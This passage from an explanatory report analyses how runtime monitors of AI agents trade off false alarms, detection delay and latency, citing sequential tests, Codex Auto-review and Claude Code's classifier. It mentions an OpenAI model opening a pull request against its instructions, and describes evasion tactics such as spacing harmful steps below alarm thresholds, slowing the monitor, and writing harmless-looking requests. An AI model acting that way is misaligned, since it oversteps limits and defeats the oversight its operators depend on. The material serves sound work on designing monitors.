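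The detector gave 12 of the 14 false alarms a probability above 0.99, so a moderately higher threshold would not have removed those 12. Hong and colleagues found a similar pattern in their detector, TRACE. Most of its false positives came from security-related terms, such as "disarm" or "webshell" (a program that gives someone remote control of a web server), which it treated as evidence of a violation.

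These errors suggest that false positives could become more common as sessions lengthen, but neither result measures that directly. False positives could also become less common, because a large amount of ordinary text can make the monitor less likely to flag any suspicious-looking step, whether harmless or harmful. The company would have to test the monitor on its own long, harmless sessions, especially those involving security work.

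### Why most flags are false when harm is rare

If *π* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, all counted per session, a monitor's precision is

*πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

*PreAct-Bench* uses this formula to estimate the precision of its monitors at realistic base rates.

A monitor that detects 80 per cent of the invented company's ten harmful sessions a day catches eight. With a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, it also flags about 500 harmless sessions, so its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is only 1.6 per cent. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.5 per cent reduces the false alarms to about 50 and raises precision to 14 per cent. Catching all ten harmful sessions while still flagging 5 per cent of harmless ones would help much less, raising precision to only 2 per cent.

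If the monitor detected 80 per cent of real cases, the company would need a false-positive rate of 0.08 per cent per session for half of the flags to be real. If one flagged step flags the whole session, that rate allows about one false alarm in 250,000 independent checks.

The argument is well known in computer security. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied it to systems that search computer logs for break-ins. His example is a small network that produces a million log records a day, grouped into 100,000 events, of which two are intrusions. If the detector catches both and raises one false alarm a day, or about one per 100,000 harmless events, two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it raises 100 false alarms a day, about 2 per cent of its alarms are real.

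Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits the usefulness of an intrusion detection system more than the detection rate does. He expected operators to lose trust in a system well before 98 per cent of its alarms were false. Studies of power station and factory operators suggested to him that even 50 per cent would be too many, though he knew of no such experiments in computer security. He expected the problem to worsen because faster computers would produce more log data without a matching rise in intrusions. Longer agent sessions could similarly add more steps to check without a matching rise in harmful ones. If each of the company's ten harmful sessions contains five harmful steps, the base rate per step is 0.0025 per cent, close to the 0.002 per cent in Axelsson's example.

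*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tests a detector for agent runs that fail at their task. Its precision was 97 to 99 per cent, but 87 per cent of the runs in the test data had failed. Precision would be much lower if failures were rarer. At a setting with a 10 per cent false-positive rate and 63 per cent detection, the expected precision is 25 per cent if one run in twenty fails, 6 per cent if one in a hundred does, and 0.6 per cent at the invented company's base rate of 0.1 per cent.

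Snowflake, a data-platform company, has published one of the few counts of what reviewers found behind real flags. Its detector examines whole agent trajectories for cyber misuse. The company ran it on a fixed set of internal data and reviewed 610 flagged sessions:

| Result of review | Sessions | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| Needs more context | 26 | 4.3% |
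| Authorised work | 561 | 92.0% |

Even if all 28 unresolved cases were real, precision would be only 8 per cent. Most of the authorised work consisted of tasks whose steps resembled those of an attack, such as defensive security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting. The detector's confidence did not reliably indicate which cases were real. Some of the 21 confirmed cases were blocked attempts, so not all of them caused harm.

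Snowflake, the vendor, made this count on its own internal data and cautions against reading it as accuracy in production. It doesn't say how many sessions the detector left unflagged or how many of those contained misuse. The 561 false alarms would mean a false-positive rate of about 5.6 per cent if the detector had examined 10,000 harmless sessions, and 0.056 per cent if it had examined a million. Snowflake also reports an accuracy of 98.2 per cent with fast models, but doesn't give the mix of harmful and harmless cases behind it. The mix matters because a monitor that never flagged anything would be 99.9 per cent accurate at the invented company.

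OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents raised far fewer alarms. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that it covered tens of millions of trajectories over five months and gave about 1,000 conversations a moderate-severity alert, many of them from OpenAI's own deliberate tests. No conversation received the highest severity. The moderate-severity alerts amount to at most about one per 20,000 trajectories, or roughly seven a day, which is few enough for people to review. The report gives no precision for these alerts, and the alert rate can also be low because a monitor misses harm. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, but employees are most likely to notice and report the conspicuous ones.

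## Alarm rules that combine evidence across steps

A monitor that flags a session at its first high score misses harmful sessions in which no single step scores high enough to trigger the alarm. Other alarm rules combine the scores of many steps, but each can miss a different kind of harm.

### Simple rules on the same scores

Suppose a monitor rates how suspicious each step is from 1 to 10 and produces these scores in three ten-step sessions. In the second session, the agent emails the whole customer list to an outsider in one step. In the third, it copies the list a few rows at a time.

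| Session | Scores |
|---|---|
| Harmless | 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 6, 1, 2, 1 |
| One grave step | 1, 2, 1, 1, 1, 2, 9, 1, 1, 1 |
| Many mild steps | 1, 2, 1, 4, 4, 5, 4, 4, 4, 4 |

Four simple rules give these results:

| Flag the session if | Harmless | One grave step | Many mild steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| the highest score is at least 8 | 6 | 9, flagged | 5 |
| the average is at least 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.3, flagged |
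| at least three scores are 4 or more | 1 | 1 | 7, flagged |
| the running sum reaches 30 | 20 | 20 | 33, flagged |

The maximum overlooks the seven mild steps, and the other three rules overlook the grave one. The average gets worse as sessions lengthen. If 190 ordinary steps with a mean score of 2 came first, the two harmful sessions would average 2.0 and 2.07, and the rule would miss both. The running sum can instead flag harmless sessions, because it never falls. At two points a step, a harmless session reaches 30 by step 15. Counts never fall either, including the one Zhang and colleagues used, which flagged a run at three suspicious verdicts.

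An alarm rule can only use evidence that the scores contain. In *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, He, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested nine measures of single steps on sessions in which an agent misused only legitimate tools. The best measure had an AUC of 0.73. They then had a language model score how far the session had departed from the user's task at each step, and used only the highest score. This simple rule gave AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99. The comparison favors the second method because it scored finished trajectories, but it suggests that a company should improve its scores before it refines its alarm rule.

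### Wald's sequential test

The weights and thresholds in those rules are arbitrary. The *sequential probability ratio test*, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s for quality control, is more principled. It weighs each result by how much more often it occurs in harmful sessions than in harmless ones.

Suppose the monitor labels each step suspicious or clear, and it labels 10 per cent of steps suspicious in harmless sessions and 50 per cent in harmful ones. A suspicious label is then five times as likely in a harmful session as in a harmless one (0.5/0.1), and a clear label is five-ninths as likely (0.5/0.9). The test adds up the natural logarithms of these ratios, so a suspicious step adds 1.61 and a clear step subtracts 0.59. These values are in *nats*, and one nat of evidence multiplies the odds that the session is harmful by *e*, or about 2.72.

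The company chooses two error rates for the whole session: *a*, the chance of flagging a harmless session, and *b*, the chance of clearing a harmful one. The test flags the session when the total reaches log((1 − *b*)/*a*), clears it when the total falls to log(*b*/(1 − *a*)), and otherwise waits for the next step. With *a* = 1 per cent and *b* = 10 per cent, the thresholds are 4.50 and −2.29. One run might go like this:

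| Step | Label | Evidence | Total |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | Suspicious | +1.61 | 1.61 |
| 2 | Clear | −0.59 | 1.02 |
| 3 | Suspicious | +1.61 | 2.63 |
| 4 | Suspicious | +1.61 | 4.24 |
| 5 | Clear | −0.59 | 3.65 |
| 6 | Suspicious | +1.61 | 5.26 |

The test flags this session at step 6. If the first four steps had all been clear, the total would have fallen to −2.35, and the test would have cleared the session at step 4.

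No other sequential test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than Wald's. *AgentAssay* (2026) uses Wald's test to check whether an agent still passes 90 per cent of its trials after an update. A test with a fixed number of trials needs about 109, while Wald's needs about 52 on average if the agent still passes at that rate.

That application suits the test because the agent's pass rate stays the same throughout. A monitored session, however, can turn harmful after many harmless steps, and a monitor that cleared it at step 4 would no longer be checking at step 120. A session can also end before the total reaches either threshold. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), which uses the test to decide when debating models have agreed, stops debates after at most six or eight rounds and records undecided cases separately. A company would need a similar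 category for sessions that its monitor has neither flagged nor cleared.

### Page's CUSUM

Removing the lower threshold keeps the monitor running, but earlier harmless steps still offset later evidence of harm. In the example, a step in a harmless session lowers the total by 0.37 nats on average, and a step in a harmful one raises it by 0.51. If the agent turns harmful at step 90, the total is about −33 and needs another 64 harmful steps to return to zero, but the agent uploads the folder before then, at step 120.

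In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page proposed the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which solves this problem. It adds up evidence in the same way but returns to zero whenever the total would become negative:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + evidence from step *t*).

*Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026), a paper on radio signals, also explains that without the reset, evidence from before the change delays detection.

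The method also works on raw scores. Suppose the monitor subtracts 3 from each score in the ten-step sessions, adds the results to a running total that can't fall below zero, and flags a session when its total reaches 5. It now catches both harmful sessions at step 7, and the harmless session's total peaks at 3.

But the reset weakens the guarantee on false alarms. After each return to zero, a harmless session can again reach the threshold by chance, and an agent that runs long enough will eventually raise a false alarm. CUSUM therefore guarantees a minimum mean time between false alarms, but doesn't limit the chance of ever raising one. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) explains that with a threshold of *h* nats, the mean time to a false alarm is at least *e*ʰ steps.

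A threshold of 4.6 nats guarantees a mean of only 100 steps before a false alarm, which is half a session at the invented company. To raise the guaranteed mean to 20,000 steps, or 100 harmless sessions, the company needs a threshold of 9.9 nats. The chance of a false alarm is then at most 1 per cent in a session of 200 steps and at most 5 per cent in a session of 1,000 steps.

The higher threshold also delays real alarms. According to the survey *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), the shortest achievable delay is roughly the logarithm of the mean time to a false alarm, divided by the mean evidence per step after the change. Here that is 9.9/0.51, or about 19 steps. If the agent turns harmful at step 90 and about half the steps after that look suspicious, the alarm comes at around step 109, before the upload.

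### E-processes and the price in delay

An *e-process* can limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the session runs. It behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets at every step that the session is harmful. The gambler can't expect a profit if the session is harmless, because the bets are then fair or unfavourable, but the money tends to grow if the session is harmful.

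In the example, the gambler's stake is multiplied by 5 after a suspicious step and by 5/9 after a clear one. In a harmless session, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 5/9 = 1, so the game is fair. In the six-step run, the stake goes from $1 to $5, $2.78, $13.89, $69.44, $38.58 and $192.90. The logarithm of the stake at each step is Wald's total.

*Ville's inequality*, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, limits the chance that the gambler's stake grows large by luck. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) states that if the session is harmless, the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/*a* is at most *a*. With *a* set to 1 per cent, the monitor raises an alarm when the stake reaches $100. If the chance of reaching $100 were higher than 1 per cent, the gambler could stop there and leave with more than the initial $1 on average, which a fair game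 doesn't allow.

The company can therefore check the total after every step without exceeding its limit on false alarms. Repeating an ordinary statistical test this way produces more false alarms than the test's stated rate. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) studied a stream of scores from a model that judges other models' answers. A standard test at the 5 per cent level, repeated after every new score, raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of streams in which nothing had changed.

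The price is delay. To reach 1/*a*, the monitor has to collect log(1/*a*) nats, so it takes roughly

log(1/*a*) / (mean evidence per harmful step)

steps to raise an alarm. With *a* = 1 per cent and half a nat per step, this is 4.6/0.5, or about nine steps.

| Chance of a false alarm per session | 0.1 nats per step | 0.5 nats per step | 1 nat per step |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 30 steps | 6 steps | 3 steps |
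| 1% | 46 steps | 9 steps | 5 steps |
| 0.1% | 69 steps | 14 steps | 7 steps |

Cutting the false-alarm limit from 1 to 0.1 per cent delays each real alarm by about five more steps if each harmful step provides half a nat of evidence, and by 23 more if the evidence is weak.

These delays apply to sessions that are harmful from the start. If harm begins at step 90, the gambler has already lost nearly everything by then. The company can avoid this by dividing the first dollar equally among the 200 steps at which harm might begin, and betting each share only from its step onward. The share for step 90 has to grow 20,000-fold to reach $100, which takes about 19 steps, the same as CUSUM. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) describes a related method, *e-detectors*, which combine separate e-processes for the possible starting points. Like CUSUM, they keep the mean time between false alarms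 above a chosen minimum.

### Tests on agents and their verifiers

Several recent papers apply these methods to agents, mostly to stop runs that are going to fail. Task failure is much more common than harm and much easier to label, so the results are only indirect evidence about safety monitoring.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) starts with a verifier, a model that scores each step by how likely the run is to succeed. The method uses past runs to estimate how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failed run than in a successful one. Because this ratio is only an estimate, the guarantee behind Ville's threshold of 1/*a* no longer holds. The method instead sets its threshold using a separate set of whole successful runs, much as Schirmer and colleagues do.

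The table shows their results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, with a false-alarm target of 40 per cent.

| Method | Failed runs caught | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Verifier's raw score | 84% | 60% |
| Estimated ratio, variant of Ville's threshold | 84% | 41% |
| Verifier's score, threshold set on past runs | 36% | 12% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold set on past runs | 78% | 31% |

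A target of 40 per cent is far too high for the invented company. With the settings that Sadhuka and colleagues used, a target of 1 per cent would require at least 765 successful runs to set the threshold. With fewer runs, the method would never raise an alarm.

In tests of E-valuator, combining evidence also gave earlier alarms. On mathematics problems, with a false-alarm target of 30 per cent, E-valuator stopped failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the alternatives. But Schirmer and colleagues found that a fixed threshold on the worst score flagged wrong answers about halfway through, much earlier than E-valuator. An "anytime" version of E-valuator also exceeded false-alarm targets of 5 and 10 per cent on one of two models.

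The two papers used different verifiers, which may explain part of the disagreement. Schirmer and colleagues also measured delay only on the failures each monitor caught, so a monitor that caught difficult failures late would look slower than one that missed them.

*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the verifier with simple rules that a person can read. A rule might fire when the agent repeats an earlier action and the tool call fails. The algorithm uses past runs to choose combinations of such conditions. A betting total rises whenever a combination fires and falls otherwise, and the system, LeBet, intervenes when the total reaches 1/*a*.

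On a set of coding tasks with a small model, LeBet saved 34 per cent of tokens and raised the share of finished runs that were correct from 18.3 to 21.6 per cent. It also stopped 13.6 per cent of the runs that would have succeeded. These percentages are consistent with a test of 120 runs in which LeBet stopped 3 of 22 successes and 29 of 98 failures. It therefore missed about 70 per cent of failures. The false-positive rate is very uncertain because it is based on only 22 successes.

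*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested CUSUM on 2,823 agent runs, many with deliberately inserted faults. A small model, fitted only to healthy runs, uses text, the agent's uncertainty and details of the action to predict what the next step should look like. CUSUM adds up the prediction errors separately for each of these three kinds of data. The alarm depends on the largest total, because an average would dilute a fault that shows up in only one. Scoring a step takes about a fifth of a millisecond.

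This memory helped more when more steps remained after the fault began. Compared with a detector that looks at each step separately, it raised detection by 9 percentage points when at most three steps remained, 14 points with four to eight, and 40 points with nine or more. This fits the delay formula, since a rule that needs several steps of evidence can't help much in a run that is nearly over.

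### Where the guarantees fail

Ville's inequality holds even if the steps aren't independent, as long as the assumed odds are right at every step of a harmless session, whatever has happened before. In the example, the monitor must label a harmless step suspicious no more than 10 per cent of the time, even if it has just done so. Suppose the chance rises to 50 per cent after a suspicious label, because the monitor rereads the same alarming text. Three suspicious labels in a row take the stake to $125. The chance of this in the first three steps alone is 2.5 per cent, which is above the 1 per cent limit for the whole session.

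Stateful monitors are especially prone to counting the same evidence more than once. If the monitor's score at step 120 already reflects the copying at step 90, adding it to the scores for steps 91 to 119 counts that copying up to thirty times. The company should either score only the new evidence at each step or estimate the odds from whole sequences of scores, as Sadhuka and colleagues do.

A poor model of normal behaviour has a similar effect even when the steps are independent. If the monitor labels 20 per cent of harmless steps suspicious but the company assumes 10 per cent, the limit on false alarms rises from 1 to about 21 per cent of sessions. If it labels 30 per cent, the total rises on average even in harmless sessions, and nearly all long ones end in an alarm.

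The assumed behaviour of *harmful* sessions doesn't affect the false-alarm limit, but it determines what the monitor catches. One suspicious step followed by three clear ones lowers the total by 0.15 nats, so an agent that spaces out its harmful steps this way could continue indefinitely without triggering an alarm.

Normal behaviour also changes between models and tasks. When Dubey set the monitor's threshold on one open model and ran the monitor on another, it flagged 75 per cent of healthy runs. Its AUC for ranking failures above healthy runs was 0.53, barely better than chance, and rose to 0.89 after recalibration on the second model. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), CUSUM rules tuned on GPT-4o mini caught 6 of 18 conversations with deliberate drift on one new model and 1 of 18 on another. The paper also reports the harder problem that reasoning quality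 declined from the first turn in ordinary conversations, so there was no stable period from which to learn what was normal.

Updates to tools, prompts or safety policies can also invalidate a calibration. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests suspending the old guarantees after such a change and rebuilding them on new data. The monitor's own model can also change without notice. To detect this, Li repeatedly rescores a fixed set of human-labelled examples with the current model. Because the examples stay the same, any shift in their scores must come from the monitor. This method detected a change of model version in all 60 test runs, but it requires extra model calls.

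The last limit of these rules is that some harm takes only one or a few steps. *PASTABench* (2026) counts an interruption as timely only if it comes before the step that triggers the harm. A rule that needs nine harmful steps to raise an alarm can't meet that standard when the first one sends the customer list. In an outside collection of 771 failed runs, Dubey found few steps in which to accumulate evidence: 61 per cent of the runs ended within three steps of the first error, and only 7 per cent had nine or more steps left. With its threshold set for 5 per cent false alarms, the CUSUM monitor caught about 5 per cent of the failures.

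The company therefore also needs a rule for single grave steps. If it allows each rule to flag at most 0.5 per cent of harmless sessions, the two together flag at most 1 per cent. The e-process then has to reach 200 instead of 100, which takes one or two extra steps if each adds half a nat of evidence. The single-step rule also needs a stricter threshold, so it will miss some grave steps that it would have caught with a 1 per cent allowance.

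## The delay that blocking checks impose on agents

A rule that flags single, seriously harmful steps can prevent harm only if the monitor finishes checking each step before it runs. The agent then has to wait for every check, and nearly all of that waiting is for harmless steps.

### From one check to a whole session

If a session has *n* steps, the monitor checks a share *q* of them before they run, and each check takes *t* seconds, the checks add

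*n* × *q* × *t*

seconds to the session. With a two-second check on every one of its 200 steps, a session at the invented company takes 400 seconds longer. If a step takes five seconds, the session would otherwise last 1,000 seconds, so the checks make it 40 per cent longer. If only 7.2 per cent of steps need a check, which is the share in one example from OpenAI, the delay falls to about 29 seconds, or 3 per cent.

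*Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a monitor that works this way. Fixed rules and a small classifier decide most tool calls within milliseconds, and a language model judges the rest in 1.2 seconds each. In the tests, the language model received only 3.1 per cent of calls, so the monitor added an average of 0.073 seconds per run. Sending it every call would have added 2.4 seconds to an average run, which has two calls to check.

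Making fewer checks can save time even if each one is slower. *AgentBouncer* (2026) tests a monitor that intercepts a coding agent's requests to the operating system. The monitor calls a language model 7.8 times per task, which lengthens the average task from 60 to 108 seconds, or about six seconds per call. A rival system, AgentSentinel, takes about 3.4 seconds per call but makes 63.7 calls per task, and tasks take more than four times as long as without a monitor.

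A monitor can also skip checking steps that change nothing. In *TACT-Bench* (2026), a model checks only the calls that would alter data, which adds fewer than one call per conversation on average. Claude Code also reuses some verdicts. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, once its classifier has allowed a connection to a server, it doesn't check that server again until new content enters the conversation.

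### What makes a check slow

A check takes longer as the record grows, because the model has more to read. Suppose a model reads 20,000 tokens a second. Without caching, it needs 3 seconds to read the 60,000 tokens at step 120 and 5 seconds at step 200. Reading takes about 500 seconds over the whole session. With a working cache, the model processes each token only once, so the total falls to about 5 seconds, plus some time to consult the stored text.

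Even on the short trajectories in *StepShield*, the judge took 850 milliseconds with the whole history, compared with 510 for the current step alone. If the history exceeds the model's context window, the judge may be unable to give a proper verdict. Claude Code can deny a network request for this reason until compaction shortens the conversation.

The time a monitor spends writing can matter more than the time it spends reading. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) compares two guard models on the same type of graphics processor. Llama Guard 3 writes only "safe" or "unsafe", about three tokens, and takes 0.15 seconds. The paper's own model writes 78 tokens, including a reason and sometimes a question for the user, and takes ten times as long. The longer verdict may still save time overall, because a person who receives only "unsafe" has to work out what was wrong.

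In *The Agent Knew* (2026), a monitoring model that reasons at length took an average of 33 seconds to reach each verdict, while the agents it monitored took between 6 and 30 seconds per turn. The paper's alternative reads the agent's internal activations in about 10 microseconds, but it requires access to the agent's model.

Blocking checks can also require extra hardware. In *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026), one monitor needed two extra graphics processors and added 1.42 seconds to an answer that took 4.91 seconds to generate. A second monitor added only 0.14 seconds but needed four extra processors.

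The table uses measured times for several checks to calculate the delay each would add to a 200-step session if it ran at every step. The checks include a small classifier from *AgentRedBench* (2026) that scans tool outputs before the agent reads them, and a Claude Haiku 4.5 judge from *Parallax* (2026).

| Monitor | Hardware | Typical check | 200 checks |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| *AgentRedBench*, small classifier | One Apple M-series core | 0.04 s | 8 s |
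| Llama Guard 3, bare verdict | One Nvidia A40 | 0.15 s | 30 s |
| *Agent-Sentry*, language-model judge | Two Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | 1.2 s | 4 min |
| *SAFETY SENTRY*, verdict with reason | One Nvidia A40 | 1.57 s | 5 min |
| *Parallax*, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic's API | 2.1 s | 7 min |
| *The Agent Knew*, long reasoning | Nvidia H100 | 33 s | 1 h 50 min |

The last column is probably too low for real sessions of this length, because the cases in *SAFETY SENTRY*'s timing test averaged fewer than six steps and the monitor never had to read a long history. Short tasks also make the total delay look small. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that its guard model takes 0.6 seconds per check and accounts for only 7 per cent of task time, but its tasks have only about four checks each.

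The developers of the best-known products give no figures for this delay. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says only that the classifier "may have a small impact" on cost and latency. OpenAI tracks the delay that its equivalent in Codex adds, but has not published the results.

### Slow outliers and queues

An average also doesn't show how long the slowest checks take. The Haiku judge in *Parallax* took a median of 2.1 seconds per call, but one call in 20 took more than 3.4 seconds and one in 100 took more than 4.8. The 4.8-second figure is rough because it comes from only 73 calls. At these rates, a session with 200 checks would have about ten that take more than 3.4 seconds, including about two that take more than 4.8.

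A few slow checks add little to a session's total time if the agent makes one tool call at a time. They matter more if it starts ten calls at once and needs all the results before it can continue, because it then has to wait for the slowest check. The chance that at least one of the ten checks is among the slowest 5 per cent is 40 per cent.

The company also needs a rule for checks that don't finish. If it blocks every step whose check takes longer than 4.8 seconds, it wrongly blocks about 1 per cent of harmless steps, more than twice the 0.4 per cent that Claude Code's classifier blocks by mistake. If it lets those steps run instead, an attacker can get past the monitor by slowing it down. For authorised cybersecurity work, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends blocking the step. Codex reports timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove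 the action unsafe.

Agents that share a monitor can also delay each other. The invented company's agents take two million steps a day. A monitor that runs one check at a time, at two seconds each, can complete 43,200 checks a day, so the company needs at least 47 copies of the monitor to check every step, or at least four to check 7.2 per cent of them.

With only the minimum number of monitor copies, each would be busy almost constantly and checks would pile up. In a standard model of a single queue with random arrivals, the average time from request to verdict is *t*/(1 − *u*), where *t* is the average time a check takes to run and *u* is the share of time the monitor is busy. If checks take two seconds on average, the average time to a verdict is 4 seconds when the monitor is busy half the time, 10 seconds at 80 per cent and 40 seconds at 95 per cent. Real waits would be shorter, because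 several copies can share a queue and a waiting agent sends no new steps. But a company that wants fast blocking checks still has to pay for monitors that are often idle.

Running many checks together uses the hardware more efficiently, but each result takes longer to arrive. *The Agent Knew* reports that each check used 3.2 seconds of processor time when 24 ran at once, a tenth of the time for a single check. On one processor, however, the whole batch would take about 76 seconds, so batching works well for after-the-fact checks but poorly when an agent has to wait for the result.

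### Letting the agent carry on

If the agent doesn't wait for the monitor's verdict, it takes about *T*/*d* unchecked steps before the verdict arrives, where *T* is the monitor's delay and *d* is the time per step. With a 30-second delay and five-second steps, the agent takes about six more steps before the monitor can stop it. In *The Agent Knew*, the slowest tenth of checks took at least 55 seconds, long enough for eleven five-second steps.

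This assumes that each check starts immediately. If the monitor handles one 30-second check at a time, it completes only 33 checks during the 1,000-second session. To keep up, the company has to run six checks at once, combine several steps into one check, or leave some steps unchecked.

Whether a six-step delay is too long depends on how early the monitor detects suspicious activity. If it flags the copying of the customer list at step 90, the verdict arrives around step 96, well before the upload at step 120. If it needs evidence from several steps and raises the alarm only at step 109, as in the CUSUM example, the agent stops around step 115, about five steps before the upload. If only the upload looks suspicious, the verdict arrives at step 126, after the data has left the company.

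*PASTABench* criticises monitors that judge a trajectory only once it has ended, because they can't defend against harm in real time. That criticism is right for an upload, but a late verdict may be good enough for an edit to a file under version control, since someone can restore the old version. Anthropic gives this ability to undo changes as a reason why ordinary edits inside a project skip auto mode's classifier.

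*Speculative Actions* (2025) describes a way to save time by letting agents act on guesses, and it applies a similar test. Acting on a guess is acceptable if the system can return to a snapshot or repair a mistake, for example by refunding an order. The paper lists deleting records and placing orders as examples of actions that can do lasting harm.

Some actions can't be undone once someone has seen the result. In the NanoGPT speedrun, an OpenAI model opened a pull request in violation of its instructions. OpenAI quickly closed it, but several participants had already seen it, and OpenAI lists six later record submissions that cite it.

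The company can sometimes hold back only the effect of an action while the agent continues. The software could hold the upload in an outbox while the agent writes its report, then send the folder once the monitor has approved it. This delays the agent only if it needs the server's reply before the check is done.

Similar methods exist for changes inside a computer system. *AOSpec* (2026) runs likely future actions in isolated copies of the agent's environment, then keeps or discards each copy depending on what the agent actually does. It is designed for speed, but it could also require a monitor's approval before keeping a copy. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tries a proposed action on a temporary layer over a model of the organisation's data, checks the result against its rules, and discards the layer if a rule fails. The work this takes depends on the number of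 changes, not the size of the data. Neither method can take back an email once it has reached another company's server.

Another option is to check one step while the agent works out the next. The software runs a reversible step immediately but holds the following step until the verdict arrives. If the agent needs *g* seconds to produce its next step, the remaining delay is *t* − *g*, or zero if the check finishes first. In the *SAFETY SENTRY* test, the agent took 3.75 seconds per step and the monitor took 1.57, so this would have eliminated the delay. However, each reversible step still starts before the monitor has finished checking it.

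Developers who use OpenAI's software kit for agents choose whether the agent waits for checks on the user's input. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, these checks run alongside the agent by default, so the agent may already have used tools when a check fails. A blocking setting prevents this. Separate checks on individual tool calls always run before the call, but they don't cover the built-in shell tool.

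### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex uses a sandbox to determine which actions have to wait. In its default mode, the agent can read files, edit files in a chosen folder and run local commands, but it has no network access. To do more, such as reach a server or edit a file elsewhere, it has to ask for approval. Auto-review sends that request to a second agent instead of the user.

In OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer reads the proposed action and a compact transcript of user messages, relevant tool calls and their outputs, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. Claude Code's classifier doesn't see tool outputs. Seeing them helps OpenAI's reviewer trace where a value came from, but also exposes it to any malicious text they contain. The reviewer can look up missing information without changing anything, though it rarely does.

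Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the result with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---:|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With Auto-review, only three of 720 requests to leave the sandbox interrupted the user, while all of them would have without it. This fits the company's estimate of about 200 times fewer stops. At these rates, 200-step sessions would stop for a person about once every 17 sessions, instead of 14 times per session. If a person took a minute to answer each request, manual approval would add 14 minutes to a session, compared with 29 seconds for automatic reviews that took two seconds each.

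The detection rates come mostly from synthetic tests. The reviewer, which used GPT-5.4 Thinking with low reasoning effort, denied 90.3 per cent of actions in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. When malicious instructions in outside text led the agent to try to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data, the reviewer denied 99.3 per cent of the actions. The rate fell to 90.2 per cent when destructive deletions and data tampering were included. Trębacz and colleagues say most of these additional misses were not serious enough to deny, and that researchers often agreed with the reviewer.

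On the hard version of a test called MonitoringBench, the reviewer rejected at least one action in 96.1 per cent of harmful trajectories. This figure may overstate how well the reviewer detects harmful actions, because rejecting a harmless action in one of these trajectories also counts as a success.

False alarms are harder to judge. The reviewer approved 99.1 per cent of a sample of requests that OpenAI employees had approved themselves. If the employees were always right, the reviewer would wrongly deny 0.9 per cent of requests, and about 12 per cent of 200-step sessions would have at least one wrong denial if errors are independent. But some of the denials may have been correct, because people also approve things they shouldn't.

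An outside test found weaker protection. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare its products with OpenAI's, and the lab tried to hijack agents with malicious instructions in outside text. The attacks succeeded 19 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and 5.8 per cent with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70 per cent. Readers might expect a much larger reduction from the 99.3 per cent detection rate. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the attacks were different, a competitor paid for the test, and OpenAI has since released a new version.

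Auto-review also doesn't monitor what happens inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it can't be relied on against a model that hides its intentions, which could do harm inside the sandbox or write a request that looks harmless. In tests, people and automated attackers also misled the reviewer into approving commands.

The method depends on how well the boundary is drawn. Like many Claude Code users, a sizeable minority of OpenAI's own users had written a rule that lets through every command starting with "python". OpenAI's users had let these commands run outside the sandbox. OpenAI advises users who get too many reviews to widen the boundary with small, specific exceptions, such as one scratch folder. OpenAI (2026) does this in its own Codex set-up by exempting common read-only commands. It also has a separate agent read the logs after a security alert, so it doesn't depend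 on blocking checks alone.

### The cost of a wrong block

When a monitor blocks a harmless step, the delay depends mostly on whether the agent must wait for a person. At the error rate of Claude Code's classifier, the invented company averages 0.8 false alarms per session. If the agent can try another way, each false alarm adds perhaps seven seconds, five for a new step and two for its check, which is less than six seconds per session. If each false alarm instead pauses the session until a person answers ten minutes later, the average delay is 480 seconds per session, more than the delay from all 200 checks.

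When Claude Code blocks an action, it tells the agent to look for a safer route and not to work around the block. Anthropic says that a false positive therefore "costs a single retry". The user has to step in only after three denials in a row or 20 in total. According to its current documentation, Claude Code no longer ends the process at that limit if no user is present. The agent keeps working, but the blocked action doesn't run.

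Codex has a similar limit and interrupts the agent after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews within a turn. The user can approve one denied action for a single retry, but the reviewer checks the request again and can still refuse it.

Retries sometimes add more delay than this. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) tests a guard that sends the agent feedback and lets it revise its plan. Average time per step rose from 1.88 to 6.98 seconds, including the guard's own checks. In the worst case, the method added 24 seconds. The longest delays usually came when the context was long and the agent had used all its attempts.

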